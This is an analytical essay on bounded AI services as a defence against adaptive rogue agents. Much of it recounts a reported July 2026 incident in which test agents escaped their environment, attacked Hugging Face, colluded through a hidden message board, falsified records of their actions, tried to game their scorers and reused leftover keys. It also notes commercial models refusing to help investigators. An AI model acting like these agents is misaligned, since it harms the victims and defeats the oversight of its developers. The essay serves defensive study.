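Every capped service will sometimes receive more cases than it can check. It must then either fail open, letting the rest through unchecked, or fail closed, blocking them. The design often determines which it does. Smith and colleagues note that a detector that only watches traffic will miss packets when it falls behind, while a system that all traffic must pass through will drop them.

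For example, suppose a service can check 10,000 requests a day and normally receives 8,000. An attacker adds 40,000 harmless requests at a cent each, for $400. If the service can't tell them apart, it checks only 21% of the total. If it lets unchecked requests through (failing open), a real attack has a 79% chance of avoiding the check, which suits an intruder. If it rejects them (failing closed), it turns away about 6,300 of the 8,000 honest requests, which suits an agent that only wants to disrupt the service.

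Happe and colleagues point out that security engineers have long favoured defaults that fail safely, but which failure is safe depends on the system. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack that would do $100,000 of damage. Each unchecked request then costs an average of $10. If turning away a customer loses $2, the service should fail closed, refusing requests it can't check. If the damage would be only $5,000, an unchecked request costs an average of 50 cents, and the service should fail open, letting those requests through. But these averages come from normal days. A real attack is much more likely during a deliberate overload, because the attacker may have caused the overload to hide one.

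As intermediate options, a service can make less urgent cases wait or switch to a method that takes less work. One internet address server that Crosby and Wallach examined stops searching its memory after 100 steps and treats the address as one it hasn't stored. Users still get an answer, but the server has to do another lookup. Methods that take less work are usually less accurate, however, and an attacker may overload the good check in order to face the weaker one.

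Sometimes the operator has no good option. Gu and colleagues describe an attack on a chain of models that already had limited queues and filters for uncertain results. The operator could either let throughput fall from 0.578 inputs per second to 0.006 or discard 96.7% of the data.

A service that checks security patches before installation faces an especially difficult choice when it is overloaded. If it fails open, letting patches through unchecked, it might install one that someone has tampered with. Failing closed blocks the patches and leaves the old flaw exposed until the overload ends, and attackers can already use the public fix to find that flaw.

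## Would bounded services hold against a rogue agent that adapts?

Most of the attacks on AI services described so far took place in experiments. In July 2026, two companies had to respond to AI agents that broke into real systems and changed their methods as they went. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws with some safeguards switched off. The agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

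The best outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Two of them work for METR, which tests AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks, and they mainly wanted to learn how to fool the program that scored them, but OpenAI and Hugging Face think the agents were looking for the answers.

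None of the reports describes an attempt at economic exhaustion, and the agents gained nothing from the defenders' expenses. But the defenders still had to detect, investigate and stop the agents, as they would with a rogue agent that was trying to exhaust their resources.

### Five and a half hours from alert to stop

OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's accounts give times for most of the work.

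| Task | Automated part | Human part | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alert at OpenAI, 27 June | Monitoring tool | Staff investigated and let the test continue | No stop |
| Rebuilding a damaged internal service, 5–6 July | Alert | Repair | About 5.5 hours |
| Cutting the agents off at Hugging Face, 13 July | AI triage of alerts | Decision and shutdown | About 58 hours after the agents first read server data |
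| Analysing over 17,000 actions at Hugging Face | AI agents read the logs | Direction | Hours instead of days |
| Beginning to stop the tests at OpenAI, 19 July | Alert | Investigation and shutdown | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Shutting down the last known copy of the model family, 29 July | None reported | Search and shutdown | 10 days after that alert |

Automated systems raised the alerts and read the logs, while people decided what to stop. In the five and a half hours before OpenAI began stopping the tests, the agents read 956 stored secrets and gained full control of one of the machines running the service.

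The rebuilt service had failed on 4 July because the agents overloaded it, apparently by accident. OpenAI blocked the flaws it had found, but the agents reached the internet again through a different flaw less than two days after the rebuild.

At Hugging Face, a language model that sorts security alerts flagged the break-in. Other tools had also produced signals, but according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, nothing connected them or raised the severity during the attack. Much of the attack took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

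Safety filters then obstructed the investigation, a problem the previous section raised only as a possibility. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the commercial models the company tried first refused to analyse the logs, because their filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines.

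Neither OpenAI's nor Hugging Face's tools linked the two companies' investigations. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI learned its agents were responsible for the attack when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

The outside investigation took three people six days on site and about $400,000 in model credits, which OpenAI provided free. That is roughly $300 for each of the 1,300 or so records of agents' work. Even at that price, Wijk and colleagues say they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The investigation began after the attack had ended, so it wasn't part of the cost of stopping it, but a defender that wants to prevent a second attack may need a similar investigation.

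OpenAI could also turn off the machines its agents ran on because it owned them, whereas Hugging Face could only shut the agents out. Defenders would not have OpenAI's option against a rogue agent running on stolen computers.

### Emergencies and decisions

Cutting off access and revoking credentials were emergency measures, and their timing depended on the attack. The companies also made slower decisions about safety. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved on 25 July, twelve days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. In August it announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. The company halted external cyber evaluations, paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and reassigned about 150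 engineers.

At $150 an hour, 150 engineers cost $180,000 for an eight-hour day, or $3.6 million for a month of 20 working days. Most of this belongs in the fixed cost *F*, because Anthropic chose how much to spend and the engineers' work may make later attacks easier to stop. It would become part of *r* only if an attacker could repeatedly provoke such a pause.

OpenAI's new rules might make that easier. If its teams can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity concerned. The rule is sensible, given that OpenAI let a test continue in June, but an agent that could fake convincing alerts could use it to interrupt research.

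### The case for boundedness

A spending cap is the most direct protection against exhaustion. Bounded services are also easier to test. If a service makes no mistakes in *n* independent test cases, its operator can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 3/*n*. Three thousand clean tests therefore support a rate below one in 1,000. At 87 cents a case, the average cost of the bug-repair agent in the previous section, they would cost about $2,600. A comparable sample is much harder to assemble for an open-ended agent, which chooses its own subtasks. But the bound applies only to cases like those tested, and an adaptive attacker will look for others.

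A defined task also makes a service easier to replace or copy. Hugging Face could change models partway through its investigation because the job of reading logs and reconstructing events stayed the same. It could also divide that job among several agents.

The last argument is that a service has no long-term aims to protect if it stops after each case. Some of the evidence from July supports this. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the unauthorised message board. Tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the total (198 of 898) but 93% of those discussed on the board. A service with a small reasoning budget and permission to answer "unclear" would probably have less reason to look for a way round its limits.

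The attack may also have weakened because agents stopped running. Many agents' runs ended early on 12 July, including those of all the central coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified, and activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. The investigators don't know why so many runs ended at once, and they think a lack of useful results also contributed to the fall.

### When bounded agents join forces

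The same incident is also the strongest evidence against relying on bounds. On paper, the agents were close to bounded services, because each had one task, a limited budget and an isolated workspace, and its run eventually ended.

Together, the agents behaved very differently. They left information for agents that started later, and ending a run does not erase what it has stored elsewhere, so the project continued when individual runs ended. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys left over from earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access.

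In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler argues that developers can prevent AI systems from colluding by giving them different training and knowledge and by limiting their memory and communication. OpenAI's test had few of these protections. Most of the activity came from copies of one model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. All of them could write to the same internal service.

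A defender could separate its services better, but not completely, because triage starts by comparing a new report with earlier ones, which requires a shared record. Every service that can write to that record can leave a message for the next one. The defender could allow only fixed entries, such as a case number and a verdict, but this would make the record less useful.

OpenAI reports that agents became over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it gave them the instructions and software it uses in its products. That is encouraging, although the experiments were preliminary. With many copies, even a low rate may not be enough. If each of *n* services has an independent probability *p* of breaking its limits, the probability that at least one does is:

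1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is one in 10,000 and 10,000 services run each day, the chance of at least one occurrence is 63% each day. One agent started the main message board in July, and more than 50 others joined within a few hours.

A monitoring service might not notice, because the agents also learned to falsify records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 records, about 7% of their collection, though every case they saw was small. OpenAI says the attempts it observed did not affect the logs its monitors read. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI is referring only to training. Either way, a defender should keep its records where the services it monitors can't change them.

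### Attacks that belong to no service

An agent can split an attack into steps that look harmless separately. For example, it might report a minor bug, log in with a valid password and request a routine software update. The triage service rates the bug as minor, the login monitor accepts the login as authorised, and the update service allows the request. Each service does its job correctly, but none is assigned to check why the three events happened together.

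The missed connections at Hugging Face were a failure of this kind. A defender could add a service that looks for connections, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of services. Ten services have 45 possible pairs and 50 have 1,225, and some attacks would involve more than two services.

A new type of attack may not fit any existing service. The defender then needs a new one, and the attacker can act while someone builds and tests it. General models shorten this delay considerably. Hugging Face could use an existing model to read its logs instead of training a special one, although someone still had to recognise that the logs needed reading.

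A general agent could in principle handle both problems, since nothing would be outside its task. In a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argued that systems that can act for themselves will outcompete those that only advise people, because they don't have to wait for a person and can choose what to learn next. Richard Ngo similarly criticized Drexler's model in *Comments on CAIS* (2019), arguing that a single system that learns across many tasks may be better at long, complicated work than a collection of services.

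Drexler's main reply is that general capability doesn't require a single general agent, because people can combine services and use AI to develop new ones. This addresses unfamiliar attacks better than it addresses coordination. During a long attack, someone or something has to decide which services to run, how much each may spend and what to try next. If an AI system makes those decisions, with access to every service and a goal of keeping the organisation safe, it is close to the open-ended agent the defender wanted to avoid.

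Such a coordinator emerged among the July agents without anyone designing it. One agent, whose task was to write a single exploit, began assigning work to others and sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with it.

A defender can put limits on its coordinator too. The coordinator could propose an hour's work within a fixed budget, and a person could approve the plan before anything ran. Approval might be fast enough to keep up with an attack. At Hugging Face, the agents took about eleven and a half hours to get from reading data on the servers to running their own commands there. A person who took 30 minutes per decision could have approved 23 plans in that time. A faster attacker would leave time for fewer, and someone would have to be on duty at night and at weekends.

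### Who may pull the plug

Some responses need legal authority as well as speed. In July the agents used a computing environment that an outside customer, also a victim, had rented from a cloud provider. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that environment while trying to stop the break-in, according to its summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). A defensive service that automatically wiped such a machine might destroy an innocent company's data and break the law.

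An organisation can authorise some actions in advance, such as revoking its own passwords or disconnecting one of its own servers, but it can't give a service the right to shut down a stranger's computer. Authorities in three countries had to act against the botnets behind the record traffic floods. A rogue agent could spread its activity across countries that cooperate poorly, so that each request for help took longer than setting up a replacement computer.

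### A second monster

*Godzilla Strategies*, a short 2022 essay by John Wentworth, ridicules plans to counter a dangerous AI by building another powerful one, comparing them to releasing a second monster to fight Godzilla. The people of Tokyo don't control the second monster either, and the fight may destroy the city. If they could make a monster that reliably did what they wanted, they would already have solved the hardest part of the problem.

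The July incident gives his argument some support. OpenAI was testing how dangerous its models were so that it could design safeguards, and the models being tested became the attackers. OpenAI now plans to have its own models continually attack its systems to find weaknesses. This may well improve security, but it creates more agents with the skills used in the July incident.

The natural reply is that a defensive service doesn't need to be dangerous itself. A packet filter has no goals of its own, and a proof checker can be much simpler than the system that wrote the proof. People have also long used dogs against wolves, although dogs can be dangerous too. Wentworth's point is that this comparison holds only while the owner can control the dog.

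His objection therefore applies more strongly to some services than to others. If the model that read Hugging Face's logs had been unreliable, the company would have had a wrong timeline, which its staff could have checked against other records. A coordinator with control of the company's networks could do far more harm before anyone noticed. Tight permissions help, but software enforces them, and in July the agents found previously unknown flaws in the software meant to contain them.

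### Choosing the weakest defender

OpenAI and Hugging Face are both technology companies with security staff, and both hired outside specialists. A rogue agent can choose a defender with much less. The cost condition gives the amount an attacker must spend to exhaust a particular defender:

*A* = (*D* − *F*) / (*r*/*a*)

Suppose a clinic has $50,000 left for responses after its fixed costs and spends $25 for every dollar the attacker spends. An attacker could use up that money by spending $2,000, or do the same to a hundred such clinics for $200,000. If a bank has $20 million for responses and spends $10 for every dollar the attacker spends, using up its money would take $2 million.

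Whether this helps the agent depends on its goal. Exhausting a clinic doesn't weaken the companies best able to stop the agent, though many clinics failing at once would take up a government's attention. Volunteer software maintainers may be better targets, because rich firms depend on projects such as curl and OpenSSL. An agent that keeps the maintainers busy can delay security fixes for banks without attacking a bank. Small states have a different weakness because they may depend on foreign companies for both their AI models and the authority to shut down an attacker's machines.

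Shared services can close part of the gap. If the hundred clinics pooled their $5 million and a common service lowered the ratio to five, exhausting the whole pool would cost $1 million, five times as much as before. But the attacker could spend that million attacking a single clinic and leave the other 99 with nothing, so the pool would need a limit for each member. With a limit of $500,000, exhausting one clinic's share would cost $100,000, 50 times as much as before pooling, and the attacker would have to exhaust ten clinics' shares to empty the pool.

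Pooled money can't replace people who know the local systems. A shared service can identify a malicious program, but only the hospital can decide whether to disconnect a scanner that patients need that afternoon. Hospitals also can't safely block everything, the way a shop might, when a service is overloaded.

Hardware may be a smaller obstacle. One reader of Hugging Face's disclosure asked what a defender without powerful computers should do in a similar attack, and another replied that four desktop AI machines could run GLM-5.2. If that is right, a regional hospital group or a small state could afford a backup model. Volunteer projects would probably still need someone else to pay for one, and every defender would need people who could use the model.

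### What tests could settle

Some of these disagreements are about facts that defenders could measure now.

| Question | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Do separate services miss attacks that a general agent would catch? | Give both the same budget and the same attackers |
| How often do services break their limits? | Run many copies on difficult and impossible tasks |
| Can people approve responses in time? | Compare approval times with how fast attackers advance |
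| Does pooling protect small defenders? | Attack one member in an exercise and measure service to the others |

These tests should let the attackers study the services and try again, because a single attempt would not show how well the defence works against attackers that adapt. They should also count the hours people spend, which the July reports leave out.

Other disagreements come from different assumptions about how capable the rogue agent is. Drexler assumes that defenders will have services as capable as the attacker and enough time to prepare them. Wentworth is concerned with systems whose work people can't reliably check. Bounds on services only delay an agent that can always find another flaw in the software that enforces permissions, but good isolation and a second layer of checks may be enough against one that can't.

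Tests on current models can't settle whether bounded services would hold against a rogue agent that adapts, because a permission system that stops every current model might fail against a better one. But they can show whether the defences are improving as fast as the attackers. For example, a defender could repeat the same exercise with each new model and record how long each repair holds (OpenAI's repair in July held for less than two days).
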